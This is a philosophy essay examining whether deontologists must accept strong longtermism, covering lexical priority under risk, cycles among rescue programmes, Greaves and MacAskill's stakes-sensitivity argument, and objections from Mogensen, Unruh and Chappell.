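One might apply the threshold to each person's chance of being helped. Huemer considers a parallel rule that forbids exposing anyone to more than a 10% risk of a rights violation. Under this rule, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random to destroy, even though this is certain to kill a million civilians. Similarly, if the people whom A would save are scattered unpredictably among 200 million, each person's chance of being saved is one in 10,000. With a threshold of one in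 1,000, none of their claims would have priority, but all 20,000 claims would if these people lived in one town that was certain to flood.

Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If a reason has a finite weight when it certainly applies, we can multiply that weight by the probability that it applies. He notes that this fits Ross's pluralism, in which no duty has infinite weight. We would then again face the difficult choice of how much weight to give future lives.

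### Attempts to save the ranking

Lee-Stronach (2018) argues in *Morality Under Risk* that some of these problems come from a poor mathematical model. If saving a living person had infinite value, A and B would both have infinite expected value, and we could not say that A was better. He proposes giving each option a separate score at each rank and comparing scores at a lower rank only when the scores at higher ranks are equal. A then scores 20,000 at the higher rank and B scores 8,000, so A is better.

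Even with separate scores, a tiny risk can decide which options are permissible. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. If the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, and the other options carry no risk of death, then the drive is wrong under the ranking, however many headaches the painkillers would cure.

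Lee-Stronach's answer is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The right threshold is the one that best serves the higher-ranked reason when officials follow it as a rule, given their limited time and information. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory would protect the public less well than one who ignored them. But he concedes that more capable decision-makers might be able to consider much smaller probabilities. A government with better statisticians would then have less room to consider future lives, even though nothing about those lives had changed.

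Which possibilities fall below the threshold also depends on how we describe them. In another of Smith's examples, one of 10 million identical pills is poisoned and the others cure headaches. If we ignore chances below one in five million, we may hand a friend a pill. But if we list each pill as a separate possibility, every possibility falls below the threshold, leaving nothing to consider. Smith would ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of sufficiently improbable ones. Picking the poisoned pill is presumably no more abnormal than picking any other, so we could not ignore it.

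Ignoring small probabilities could also remove the case for reducing extinction risk. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) notes that the same strategy solves Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises such a large reward for your wallet that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. If the government ignores any change in probability below one in 100,000, it can ignore the truck crash and build the refuge in the north, but it must also ignore Programme B's one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk.

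The government could instead ignore only outcomes that are themselves improbable. It could then count B's effect if extinction has, say, a 5% chance either way. But some road deaths are nearly certain whichever site it chooses, so the small increase in their expected number would count too. The living would again be better off with the southern site, and future lives would not affect the choice.

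Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities with ordinary expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach develops this approach in his thesis by capping the total value of curing headaches below the value of saving one life. If saving a life is worth 10 units, curing many headaches might be worth 5. A donor should then save a life for certain rather than cure any number of headaches, but should cure the many headaches rather than take a 1% chance of saving a life, which is worth only 0.1. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, also find bounded values more promising than infinite ones. They say that if a life had infinite value, nothing trivial could outweigh any risk to it, however small.

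This lets the government choose the northern refuge. If humanity's future is worth almost as much as one living person's life, an extra one-in-10,000 chance of that future matters nearly a hundred times as much as a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. But the future lives under Programme B would add less than a millionth of a rescue to its score. B is better than A only if the ceiling is above 12 billion rescues, and this ceiling is below one. The approach makes lexical priority workable under risk by giving the whole future less value than one person alive today.

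### Letting future lives decide rough ties

A more natural fix is to choose based on future lives whenever the options are roughly equal for the living. Under a strict ranking, future lives would almost never affect the choice, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a truck crash would take priority. That chance is clearly within any sensible margin of rough equality.

Suppose we treat options as roughly equal if the numbers of living people they save differ by less than 7,000. Add a Programme C, halfway between A and B:

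| | Living people saved, in expectation | Future lives secured, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 20,000 | 0 |
| Programme C | 14,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Programme B | 8,000 | 100,000,000 |

C saves 6,000 fewer living people than A, which is within the margin, so its future lives make it better than A. B is better than C for the same reason. But B saves 12,000 fewer living people than A, which is outside the margin, so A is better than B. Each programme is worse than one of the others.

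Changing the margin does not prevent cycles. With a margin of 13,000, B is better than A, but we can add a Programme D that saves 2,000 living people and secures 150 million future lives. D is then better than B, and A is better than D, which completes a cycle. A proportional margin also allows cycles. If options count as roughly equal when one saves up to 45% fewer living people than the other, A, C and B form the same cycle as before.

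Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, describes a similar pattern in science. He argues that when scientists judge theories by several independent criteria, at least one of which is nonlinear in a certain sense, one theory can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. In the programme case, the margin creates the nonlinearity, because a difference of 12,000 living people settles the choice while a difference of 6,000 has no effect on it.

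### Choosing from the whole set

A defender can reply that a government choosing among three programmes should not compare them two at a time. This reply can be modelled on Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), which defends adding up weaker claims only when they are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out this principle clause by clause. Lee-Stronach illustrates it with a choice between saving one life, curing 1,000 migraines and curing ten billion mild headaches. Suppose that the headaches together outweigh the migraines, and the migraines together outweigh the life, but a headache is too minor to compete with a life. Voorhoeve would first rule out curing the headaches, because a life is at stake, and then choose curing the migraines over saving the life.

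For the three programmes, the corresponding rule is to discard any option that saves at least 7,000 fewer living people than the option that saves the most, then choose the remaining option that secures the most future lives. A saves the most living people, and B is discarded because it saves at least 7,000 fewer. Of the remaining two, C secures more future lives, so the government should choose it.

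Johanna Privitera's *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2018) argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems created by these cycles. As Lee-Stronach reports her objection, people with headaches can complain that the migraines were chosen even though the headaches outweighed them and were defeated only by the life. Supporters of B have the same complaint about C. If A lost its funding, the government should switch from C to B, even though it was not going to choose A.

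This is less strange than it first appears, because what we owe the living plausibly depends on how much we could have done for them. When A is available, choosing B leaves 12,000 people to die who could have been saved. Without A, the government could have saved at most 14,000 people, so choosing B leaves only 6,000 such people to die.

The rule has a harder problem inside the margin, where an option that saved 13,001 living people and secured one future life would be better than A. The government would therefore have to let 6,999 people die for one extra future life. Giving future lives a finite weight inside the margin would avoid this. The margin would then only cap how many living people the government may leave unsaved for the sake of the future.

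With such a cap, many choices among options that are nearly best for the living would still depend on future lives. This may be enough for moderate longtermism if those choices are common and important. It is not enough for strong longtermism, since A remains better than B when they are the only two options, however many people might come after us. The cap would also need to cover the whole budget, because if it applied to each decision separately, a government that made 100 such decisions could leave almost 700,000 people unsaved.

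### Accepting the cycle

A defender might instead accept that obligations can be intransitive. On this view, we ought to choose C over A, B over C and A over B, and no further principle reconciles these judgements. Intransitivity is easier to accept for obligations than for the value of outcomes, because an obligation may depend on which people we would be failing to help. But the three judgements alone do not determine what a government should do when all three programmes are available.

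The pairwise judgements also make policy depend on the order in which proposals arrive. Suppose a government starts with A and compares each new proposal only with its current policy. It should adopt C, then B, then D, and end up saving 2,000 living people instead of 20,000. If it also compared each proposal with A, it would accept C but reject B and D. The judgements therefore support something close to strong longtermism if the government considers only its current policy, but only a modest concession to future lives if it also considers A.

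## The argument from high stakes to obligation

Deontologists can agree with Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that all the consequences of our actions matter, whenever they happen, and still deny that anyone has to choose the option with the best consequences. Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap with their stakes-sensitivity argument, which has two premises in the 2021 version of their paper:

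1. If a very large amount of value is at stake, no serious side constraint applies, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, then one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions facing agents today meet all three conditions.

It follows that one ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. The argument is valid because the second premise places them in the class that the first premise covers.

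Axiological strong longtermism connects this conclusion to the far future. It holds that every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. An agent who ought to choose a near-best option therefore ought to choose one with both features, which is what deontic strong longtermism claims. The axiological thesis has to cover every near-best option, because if buying bednets were also near-best overall, a government could meet its obligation by buying them.

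An option is near-best if it delivers a large enough share of the greatest available benefit. Suppose the most good we can do for the far future, without net harm in the near future, is ten times the most we can do for the near future. Greaves and MacAskill prove that, in that case, any option delivering at least 90% of the greatest available benefit does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future. If every future life counts fully, Programme B is worth 100,008,000 lives and Programme A is worth 20,000, about 0.02% as much, so only B is near-best.

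### How little the first premise claims

Someone who accepts the first premise can still believe in absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, because the premise applies only where there is no serious constraint. They can also hold that a parent may always save her own child, because that prerogative is not minor. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that moderate deontologists already accept a stronger claim, that high enough stakes can override even the most serious constraints.

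Greaves and MacAskill support the premise mainly with examples. Kant thought that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and a common objection is that he ignored how much was at stake. In wartime, people plausibly lose their ordinary prerogatives to consume luxuries, live with their families and avoid significant risks to their lives. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* adds a case with two buttons, where only the first one pressed works. One saves a drowning stranger and the other supports the arts. Some people may think that an art lover can permissibly press the arts button, but it would be indecent to do so if the other button would avert a genocide.

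In all these examples, the people in danger already exist and have claims to be helped. But the premise covers value in general, including value that consists mostly of lives that would otherwise never begin. The examples give much less support to the premise when it is applied to value of that kind.

The same gap affects Greaves and MacAskill's reply to philosophers who deny that outcomes can be good or bad overall. They say these philosophers must still explain why minor constraints and prerogatives give way when the stakes are huge, and they expect any such explanation to lead to similar conclusions. But one explanation is that many people have strong claims to be saved, and that explanation does not extend to people who will never exist. Charlotte Unruh rejects the premise more directly, arguing that beneficence never included a general duty to do the most good.

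### Whether the later wording escapes Mogensen's dilemma

The 2019 version of the argument relied on a broader claim, which Mogensen's *Staking our future* calls the Stakes Principle. On this principle, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison when the stakes are high, so one ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen argues that the principle is either empty or open to counterexample. If "high" means high enough to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant, the principle is true by definition but does not help us identify the choices it applies to. If "high" means only that a lot of value is at stake, the principle conflicts with the common view that we ought to rescue a man from painful electric shocks even if this interrupts a football broadcast, however many people are watching.

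The 2021 wording has content because it lists constraints and prerogatives separately from the stakes, but "comparatively minor" is ambiguous. It could mean small compared with the value at stake. Even a person's prerogative to keep her own life might then count as minor when 100 million lives are at stake, and the premise would no longer be modest. The premise is both modest and informative if the phrase instead means minor by ordinary standards, like the sacrifice involved in giving to one charity instead of another. Greaves and MacAskill seem to intend this second meaning, since they contrast the sacrifices they have in mind with those that an absolute prerogative might cover.

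The counterexample still applies to the new wording. If enough people are watching, the total value of their enjoyment is very high. Leaving the man in pain is a failure to help, so it violates no constraint against harm, and it requires no sacrifice from the potential rescuer. All three conditions hold, so the premise implies that one ought to leave him there. His claim to be rescued is neither a constraint nor a prerogative, so none of the conditions covers it. One could add a fourth condition, that nobody has a strong competing claim to help, but then the second premise would be false of the two-programme case, because the people whom only Programme A would save have such a claim.

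Mogensen does not think the broadcast case is central to the debate about longtermism, since a good life in the far future is not a trivial benefit. His main objection uses a non-identity case much like Parfit's example of Clare. Hiroko can conceive a child now who will be born blind, or wait a year and conceive a different child who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers welfare and that Hiroko will be equally well off whatever she does. He thinks waiting would be better but doubts that she has to wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have the sighted one. It would be surprising if having the blind child became wrong just because she could have the sighted child instead.

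Hiroko's choice involves much less value than the future of humanity, but Mogensen raises the stakes by repeating the choice. If she may conceive without waiting the first time, she may presumably do so each time, and the total difference in value can grow without limit. If this is right, her plan meets all three conditions of the 2021 premise, yet she has no obligation to choose the better option.

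Mogensen explains this with a distinction between reasons that justify and reasons that require. The chance to save a life at great personal risk can justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but it does not require anyone to take the risk. On what he calls the Non-Requiring View, the goodness of a new life provides only a justifying reason, so it can make having a child permissible despite the burdens on other people, but not obligatory. He considers a version on which we can still be obliged not to create people who would suffer terribly. On this version, a government could permissibly fund Programme B, but the 100 million future lives would not oblige it to, and neither would any larger number.

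The argument is weakest in its judgement about Hiroko, since many people think she ought to wait. Mogensen offers the comparison with childlessness only to shift the burden of proof, because he accepts that permissions are not always transitive. Greaves and MacAskill reply with their climate example, which gives more support to a duty to improve future lives than to a duty to prevent extinction. Few people think Hiroko would be obliged to have a happy child rather than no child.

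### Donations, budgets and careers

The second premise is easiest to defend for a philanthropist who has already set aside $10,000 for charity. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending the money on AI safety would secure 10,000 of the 10^14 expected future lives, while spending it on bednets would save 2.5 people. The donor gives up the same sum either way, and she violates no constraint unless she has already promised the money elsewhere. She may miss the satisfaction of seeing results, but this is a minor loss. The main doubt about this case is whether the stakes are high when they depend on a one-in-ten-billion chance.

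Governments face larger probabilities than individuals do, and Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions. A government has no family or personal projects, so its citizens bear any personal sacrifice its decisions require. If Programme B cost $100 million, each of 330 million Americans would pay about 30 cents. Greaves and MacAskill cite Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality, and suggest that the higher stakes of public decisions partly explain this. But governments have duties to their own citizens that private donors lack, and these may count as serious constraints on public spending. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the premise is less clear when a society decides how much to spend on the far future in total.

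They treat career choice as one of the clearest cases, which is harder to accept. If a nurse who loves her work retrains for a job in pandemic policy, she changes how she will spend most of her working life. Chappell's claim that people are sovereign over their central life projects would also cover many careers. The premise is plausible for a student who would be equally happy in either job. For the nurse, it holds only if the prerogative to keep doing work she loves is comparatively minor, and many deontologists introduced prerogatives to protect just this kind of commitment.

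### How large a sacrifice a prerogative can protect

Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, asks whether a prerogative can prevent the far future from making extreme demands on us. He starts from Samuel Scheffler's proposal that people may give their own interests extra weight. In its simplest form, morality requires an act only if it maximises:

own welfare + (1/*k*) × total welfare of everyone else

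The multiplier *k* is the weight of a person's own welfare relative to a stranger's. If *k* is 1,000, nobody is obligated to give up their life to save fewer than 1,000 people.

Mogensen first assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is then worth 100 million lives, so a person may refuse to die for such a reduction only if *k* is at least 100 million. Nick Bostrom's less conservative estimates assume a 1% credence in a future with space settlement and digital minds. On these estimates, a reduction of one in 10^20 is worth 10^20 lives, so *k* would have to be at least that large.

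Mogensen objects to accepting a huge *k* to avoid such demands, because *k* also limits what we must do for people alive now. Under plausible assumptions about risk, nobody has to accept a risk of death greater than *n*/*k* to save *n* people for certain. If *k* is 10^20, nobody would have to take a one in 10 billion risk of death to save all 8 billion people now alive, even though an ordinary drive to the supermarket is much riskier.

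A deontologist who gives new lives less weight than existing ones can use a smaller multiplier. Suppose someone could achieve the effects of Programme B only by giving up her life. The table shows how large *k* must be for her to be permitted to refuse, and what the same *k* would imply for an ordinary rescue.

| Weight of a new life (*w*) | *k* needed to protect her life | Greatest risk of death she must accept to save 1,000 people for certain |
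|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | about 1 million | about 0.1% |
| 1 | about 100 million | about 0.001% |

If *w* is 0, the prerogative is large but still leaves her with serious duties to rescue people, whereas if *w* is 1, she hardly has to take any risk for them. A low weight helps less as the expected number of future lives grows. With 10^24 expected lives and a weight of 0.01, *k* would have to be about 10^16.

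These results show how hard it would be to extend the stakes-sensitivity argument to large sacrifices. The extension would need a stronger premise, such as that high enough stakes override any prerogative, and a deontologist can reject that premise while accepting Greaves and MacAskill's. The results do not refute the original argument, because its first premise does not apply to someone who would have to give up her life.

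Minor sacrifices can also add up to a major one. Giving another $100 is a small loss for most people in rich countries, and by the AI safety estimate it secures 100 future lives. If the premise applies to each gift separately, the donor has to keep giving until another $100 would be a serious loss. To avoid this conclusion, we have to judge her sacrifices together and limit the total that morality can require.

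Greaves and MacAskill take no position on where the limit is, but they doubt that our society or most people in rich countries are anywhere near it. If the limit were a tenth of a person's income, the argument could show how she should use that tenth, but not that she must give a fifth. A fixed limit avoids the need to choose a value for *k*, but it would allow someone who had already given her tenth to refuse to spend another $100 to save a billion people. Few people would accept this, so the limit would probably have to rise in emergencies.

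### Whether the emergency would ever end

Wartime sacrifices are easier to justify because most wars end. Elizabeth Ashford similarly argues that morality demands so much of the rich today because extreme poverty is a constant emergency, and that it would demand less in a fairer world. Mogensen uses a model of economic growth based on Frank Ramsey's 1928 work to show that this defence of demanding obligations fails for the far future.

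In the model, everyone in a generation is equally wealthy. Each generation consumes part of the capital it inherits and leaves the rest to grow at a rate *r*, and there is a constant risk of extinction, *δ*. The share of output that each generation should save is approximately:

(*r* − *δ*) / (*η* × *r*)

*η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a 10% increase in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor people. With a return of 4% and an extinction risk of 0.1%, each generation should save 97.5% of its output, even though nobody is poor relative to their contemporaries.

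The exact figure depends on Ramsey's very simple model. Critics including Nicholas Stern object that the model leaves out productivity growth that would happen without any saving, and that including this growth lowers the figure substantially. But James Mirrlees tried to make the model more realistic and still found that present generations should save up to half their net income.

Raising *η* to 2 has a similar effect, cutting the savings rate to about 49%, but also increases what the rich owe their poor contemporaries. Someone who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to keep someone living on $360 a year from losing 1% of it. Economists also lower the savings rate by discounting future welfare simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, lowering one living person's risk of death by one in a million would be about as valuable as preventing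 4 × 10^15 deaths in 5,000 years. Mogensen thinks it more reasonable to limit the sacrifices that morality can require than to change how we value outcomes.

This weakens the analogy with war. If existential risk is unusually high today and will soon fall, our situation may resemble a wartime emergency. But if every generation faces such high stakes, an emergency rule would suspend people's prerogatives permanently.

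Some philosophers reply that demanding theories are no harsher than their rivals, because a theory that lets the rich keep their money leaves the poor much worse off. Mogensen argues that this reply fails when the money would go to the far future. Because of the non-identity problem, failing to help usually makes no future person worse off, unless that person's life is not worth living. Meanwhile, the poor lose the help they could have received.

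Another way to limit demands is to require only a fair share, meaning what each person would have to give if everyone did their part. This greatly reduces what any one person owes to the global poor. Mogensen argues that it does not help limit what we owe to the far future, because savings do more good if later generations also save, and preventing extinction matters more if they are careful too. Even if earlier generations failed to do their part, by saving too little and leaving us with nuclear weapons, this would not reduce our share in Liam Murphy's version of the view, which limits each person's sacrifice to what it would be if everyone complied from now on.

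Appealing to fair shares may still do more to limit obligations to reduce existential risk than obligations to save, because there may be only a limited number of projects worth funding. If the only projects worth funding were Shulman and Thornley's proposed measures and a few refuges, someone who had paid her share could refuse to cover for people who had not, even with 10^14 future lives at stake.

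## Whether beneficence requires the best or leaves a choice

Greaves and MacAskill's first premise assumes that, when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose a near-best option unless a constraint or prerogative excuses them. Charlotte Unruh rejects this assumption in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2025). She thinks deontologists can deny that we have any general duty to make things go best from an impartial perspective. If there is no such duty, someone who could choose the best option without violating a constraint or giving up anything important may still choose a worse one, however much is at stake.

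### Two ideas of beneficence

Suppose Maria has a free Saturday, with no promises to keep or debts to repay. For Ross, beneficence is a standing duty, so she must spend that Saturday and every later free one doing as much good as she can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that Ross's view avoids the common objection that consequentialism would have us kill one person to save two, but, like consequentialism, is still open to the objection that it demands too much of us.

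The main alternative is an imperfect duty, which requires people to help others often enough but lets them choose when, whom and how. If Maria has volunteered on the last three Saturdays, she may go fishing on the fourth. She may also teach adults to read instead of raising money for bednets, even if the bednets would do more good. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) uses imperfect duties to defend a moderate answer to Peter Singer, who holds that we must give until giving more would cause us or our dependants as much suffering as it relieved. In *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, Davis (2024) defends a minimalist answer, on which people have to contribute to aid only if they have voluntarily taken on an obligation to do so.

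A prerogative could also allow Maria to go fishing, but it differs from latitude in beneficence when the better option requires no extra sacrifice. For example, a donor who has already set aside $10,000 for charity can't use the cost to justify choosing a less effective charity, since she gives the same amount either way. She may still choose it if beneficence gives her latitude over whom to help.

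Beneficence could leave people free to choose how much to give without leaving them free to choose where. One could think that Maria has done enough this month but that, if she does give up another Saturday, she should not help one person when she could just as easily help that person and another. Longtermists can more easily accept freedom over how much to give than freedom over where, because their argument is mainly about where to direct money and effort that people have already set aside.

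### Wiggins's criticism of Ross

Unruh draws on the philosopher David Wiggins's criticism of Ross. Ross complained that the consequentialists of his day overlooked "the highly personal character of duty", but Wiggins thought Ross made a similar mistake when he turned beneficence into a general duty to promote what is good. In Wiggins's view, beneficent people help one person, rescue another or promote some cause because each of these matters in its own way, not simply to increase the total amount of good. Most duties of beneficence come from the agent's history, from who the agent and the beneficiary are, or from goals the agent has already taken on, and they are often optional.

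This account fits Ross's first formulation, about beings whose condition we can improve, better than his second, which covers lives that would otherwise never begin. But Wiggins's mention of causes leaves room for a personal kind of longtermism. A virologist who has committed herself to preventing pandemics may have a duty, which a music teacher lacks, to continue that work. Preventing extinction would then be an admirable vocation but not a priority for everyone.

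Unruh denies that there is an unlimited duty to do good, so she does not need prerogatives to protect people from it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes her as saying that prerogatives instead let people "exercise latitude in aspects of their lives that have to do with aiding others". On her view, people should help others often enough, but they need not choose the option that is best for others, even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

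Latitude of this kind suits individuals better than governments, because it lets people shape their lives around their personal commitments, which a government does not do. If a health minister bought a less effective vaccine because he was fond of the town that made it, few people would defend his choice as permissible. Even if Unruh is right about donors, she would need a further argument to show that a government may choose freely between Programme A and Programme B.

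In the same essay, Chappell objects that Unruh uses Wiggins misleadingly when she describes beneficence as limited "by its true nature". Wiggins revised Ross first by making beneficence personal, and second by restricting it so that we have no beneficent reason at all to commit an atrocity, even one with the best long-term results. The phrase Unruh quotes comes from the second revision. Greaves and MacAskill can accept this restriction, since their premise already excludes cases with serious constraints. Only the claim that beneficence is personal could support Unruh against them.

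### The costless rescue

Chappell agrees that beneficence should be concern for individuals, but he denies that this limits how much good we should do. A lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others might care about each of the six for their own sake. If she gives each life equal weight, she will save the five without thinking about the total amount of good in the world. On Chappell's view, utilitarians can describe her choice as maximising value even if that isn't her motive.

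Chappell extends this to people who do not exist yet. When we avoid creating a child who would suffer terribly, we act for the child's sake in some loose sense, even though the child then never exists. He infers that we can likewise have reason to create happy people for their own sakes. The comparison supports the idea that beneficence can concern merely possible people, but it doesn't show that the two reasons are equally binding, since only ignoring the first leaves someone with a complaint.

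In Chappell's main counterexample, a stranger is drowning in a pond, and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. You could press it without any sacrifice. Instead, you lift your finger, explaining that you are committed to promoting music and that this rescue would not advance it. Chappell thinks this would be indecent and concludes that everyone's interests must give us at least some reason to help them.

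Unruh can accept that the stranger's interests give you a reason to press the button. She allows for reasons to aid people, and says the strength of these reasons plausibly depends on our commitments and relationships "in addition to or instead of" the number of interests at stake. She has more difficulty explaining why you *must* press it. One solution is to combine the imperfect duty to give aid with a strict duty of easy rescue. Wiggins's account leaves room for this because he lets duties arise from the agent's situation, and your situation includes a drowning man you can save by pressing the button.

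If emergencies are an exception, it matters whether the risk of extinction is an emergency. Barry and Lawford-Smith, in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, observe that most people think we can eventually do enough to satisfy our duties to help those in severe need, but may make exceptions for some emergencies and for opportunities to prevent catastrophic risk, when helping requires no significant further sacrifice. With such an exception, even a limited duty of beneficence could require a government to fund Programme B if the money would otherwise sit unused. The exception would not settle the choice between A and B, because the 20,000 people whom A would save also face an emergency.

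Chappell also challenges Unruh's claim that people need not choose what is best for others even when it is "not particularly costly". He suggests replacing this phrase with "literally costless in every way", which he thinks makes it clearer that her position is irrational. The new wording helps his argument about the drowning stranger, but it helps less with actual donors. A donor who has supported the same clinic for ten years would give up a project she cares about by switching to AI safety, even though she would spend no more money. Chappell would have to say that the donor's attachment to the clinic is minor compared with what is at stake, which Unruh disputes.

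### What is most worth doing

In another reply, Chappell sets duty aside. He thinks good people ask which option is most worth choosing, not just how little they can get away with doing, and they give due weight to everything that matters, including any constraints. If "ought" is used in this more ambitious sense, to mean what is most worth choosing, he considers the stakes-sensitivity premise indisputable, because doing more good is better than doing less, other things being equal.

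In her chapter, Unruh anticipates this reply, which reads the conclusion of the stakes-sensitivity argument as a claim about what is better, not about what morality requires. She responds that if sacrifices for present people and for future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the high stakes make. Saving resources for the future seems to become one of many ways to fulfil an imperfect duty. Chappell finds this puzzling, because a virtuous person who has fulfilled her duty may still want to know where her money would do the most good.

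Chappell is more convincing here. A hospital volunteer who has already done her share can sensibly ask which of two extra shifts would help more patients. But his reply makes longtermism easier to decline, since a donor who chooses bednets over AI safety would pass up the best option without necessarily doing wrong. It also leaves open how much future lives count. Someone who thinks creating a new life matters less than 0.00012 times as much as saving an existing person will still judge Programme A most worth doing.

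### Reasons that justify and reasons that require

Mogensen's distinction between reasons that justify and reasons that require comes from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. In *Staking our future*, the person who could break a lunch promise to attempt a risky rescue has a third option of staying at home and playing video games.

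| Choice | Permissible? |
|---|---|
| Attempt the risky rescue instead of keeping the promise | Yes |
| Play video games instead of attempting the risky rescue | Yes |
| Play video games instead of keeping the promise | No |

If reasons had only one kind of strength, these judgements would be hard to reconcile. The reason to attempt the rescue would be at least as strong as the reason to keep the promise, which is stronger than the reason to spend an afternoon playing games, so she would have to attempt the rescue instead of playing. Gert's distinction reconciles the judgements, because the chance to save a life at great risk can strongly justify the attempt while doing very little to require it.

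Gert also thinks that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. Self-interest is a plausible example. The danger of surgery can justify refusing to donate a kidney, but you do nothing immoral by turning down a holiday you would have enjoyed.

Mogensen uses this distinction to challenge a simple account of how value leads to obligation. On this account, a valuable outcome gives us a moral reason in proportion to its value, we ought to act on that reason unless a strong enough reason opposes it, and we are obliged to do whatever we morally ought to do. Philosophers have questioned each step. Michael Tooley denies that the value of a happy life gives us a moral reason to create it. Jonathan Dancy thinks some reasons make an option attractive without making it something we ought to choose. John Broome suggests that we can separate "ought" from obligation. For example, it is natural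 to say that you ought to try a mangosteen if you never have, but odd to say you are obliged to.

If Broome's separation also holds in ethics, part of the dispute over deontic strong longtermism is about the word "ought". Chappell could be right that we ought to choose what is near-best for the far future even if Mogensen is right that we have no obligation to do so. Mogensen allows that purely justifying reasons may support this weaker "ought".

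### Whether Hiroko has to wait

Mogensen thinks that anyone who says Hiroko must wait to conceive a sighted child, instead of conceiving a blind child now, has to explain why this choice differs from choices in which one option is to have no child. His comparison with childlessness does not prove that she may conceive the blind child now. He considers several explanations of the difference.

The most obvious explanation, that giving up motherhood would be too great a sacrifice, doesn't seem to explain why Hiroko may have the blind child when she could not have another. Mogensen assumes that she would be equally well off without a child, and she still seems free to have one. Nor does the fact that waiting is better explain why she must wait, since having a happy child may also be better than having none, and most people think she is free to remain childless.

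Elizabeth Harman's alternative explanation is that Hiroko would harm the blind child by creating it, when she could have provided similar benefits to another child without the harm. Mogensen replies that a doctor who can save only one of two patients does not have to choose the one who would recover painlessly over the one whose recovery would be painful. The comparison is imperfect because both patients have a claim to be saved, and it might be unfair to hold a painful recovery against one of them. Neither of Hiroko's possible children has a claim to exist, so choosing the one who would have a better life involves no similar unfairness.

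Chappell's view of procreation suggests another explanation, which Mogensen's stipulation about cost does not rule out. If people are sovereign over their bodies, Hiroko may remain childless even if having a child would not make her life worse. This permission would come from her authority over her body, not from a weakness in the reason to create happy people. A duty to wait a year would interfere with that authority much less than a duty to have a child, so she might have only the duty to wait. One could object that the timing of a pregnancy is also hers to decide.

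Mogensen gives a further reason to doubt that Hiroko must wait. Few people think she would have to wait for a child with superhuman senses if she could have an ordinary child now, even if the difference in welfare were just as large. And nobody thinks she must have an ordinary child instead of breeding a horse, though many think she should avoid conceiving a child with the mental abilities of a horse. Our judgements therefore seem to depend on whether someone would fall below what is normal for their kind, and Mogensen doubts that normality can matter so much. When summarising the argument, Francis avoids this issue by starting from a choice between a mildly happy child and no child.

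This matters for longtermism because future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are. Most improvements to their lives would replace people who are well off by our standards with people who are even better off, and the judgement that we must choose the better lives is weakest in such cases. A permanent tyranny is different, because it could leave people far below any reasonable standard. Mogensen also concedes that our inconsistency could support the opposite conclusion, and that perhaps Hiroko should wait for the child with superhuman senses too.

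### Repeating the choice

Mogensen imagines Hiroko facing the same choice a billion times, which brings the stakes closer to those of humanity's future. If waiting adds as much value each time as a tenth of a good life, and she never waits, the total loss equals 100 million good lives, as many as Programme B secures in expectation. Mogensen thinks that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may even plan in advance to do so every time.

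The step from one choice to a billion is doubtful if beneficence is an imperfect duty. Maria may go fishing on any particular Saturday, but she is not permitted to plan to spend every Saturday fishing and never help anyone. Similarly, Hiroko might be free not to wait on any one occasion without being free to adopt a policy of never waiting. Mogensen assumes that the later choices are like the first in every relevant respect. A defender of imperfect duties can reply that a long record of passing up chances to do good is a relevant difference.

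If the reason to create better lives were purely justifying, repetition would make no difference, because reasons with no requiring strength cannot add up to a requirement. The repeated case then supports Mogensen's conclusion only for those who already accept his view of the reason. Unruh's view allows a different conclusion, that people must do something substantial for others over a lifetime but may do it for people alive now.

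### From better lives to extinction

Mogensen's argument concerns improving the lives of a fixed number of future people. He focused on such cases because the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper set aside the controversial question of whether adding happy people is good. The 2021 version covers both preventing extinction and improving the future if humanity survives. Programme B falls under preventing extinction, since it affects whether future people exist at all.

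The closest comparison is therefore Hiroko's choice between having a happy child and having no child. Mogensen's starting point is more secure in this case, because far more people agree that she may remain childless than that she may have the blind child. His Non-Requiring View also applies directly to Programme B, because it concerns additional lives.

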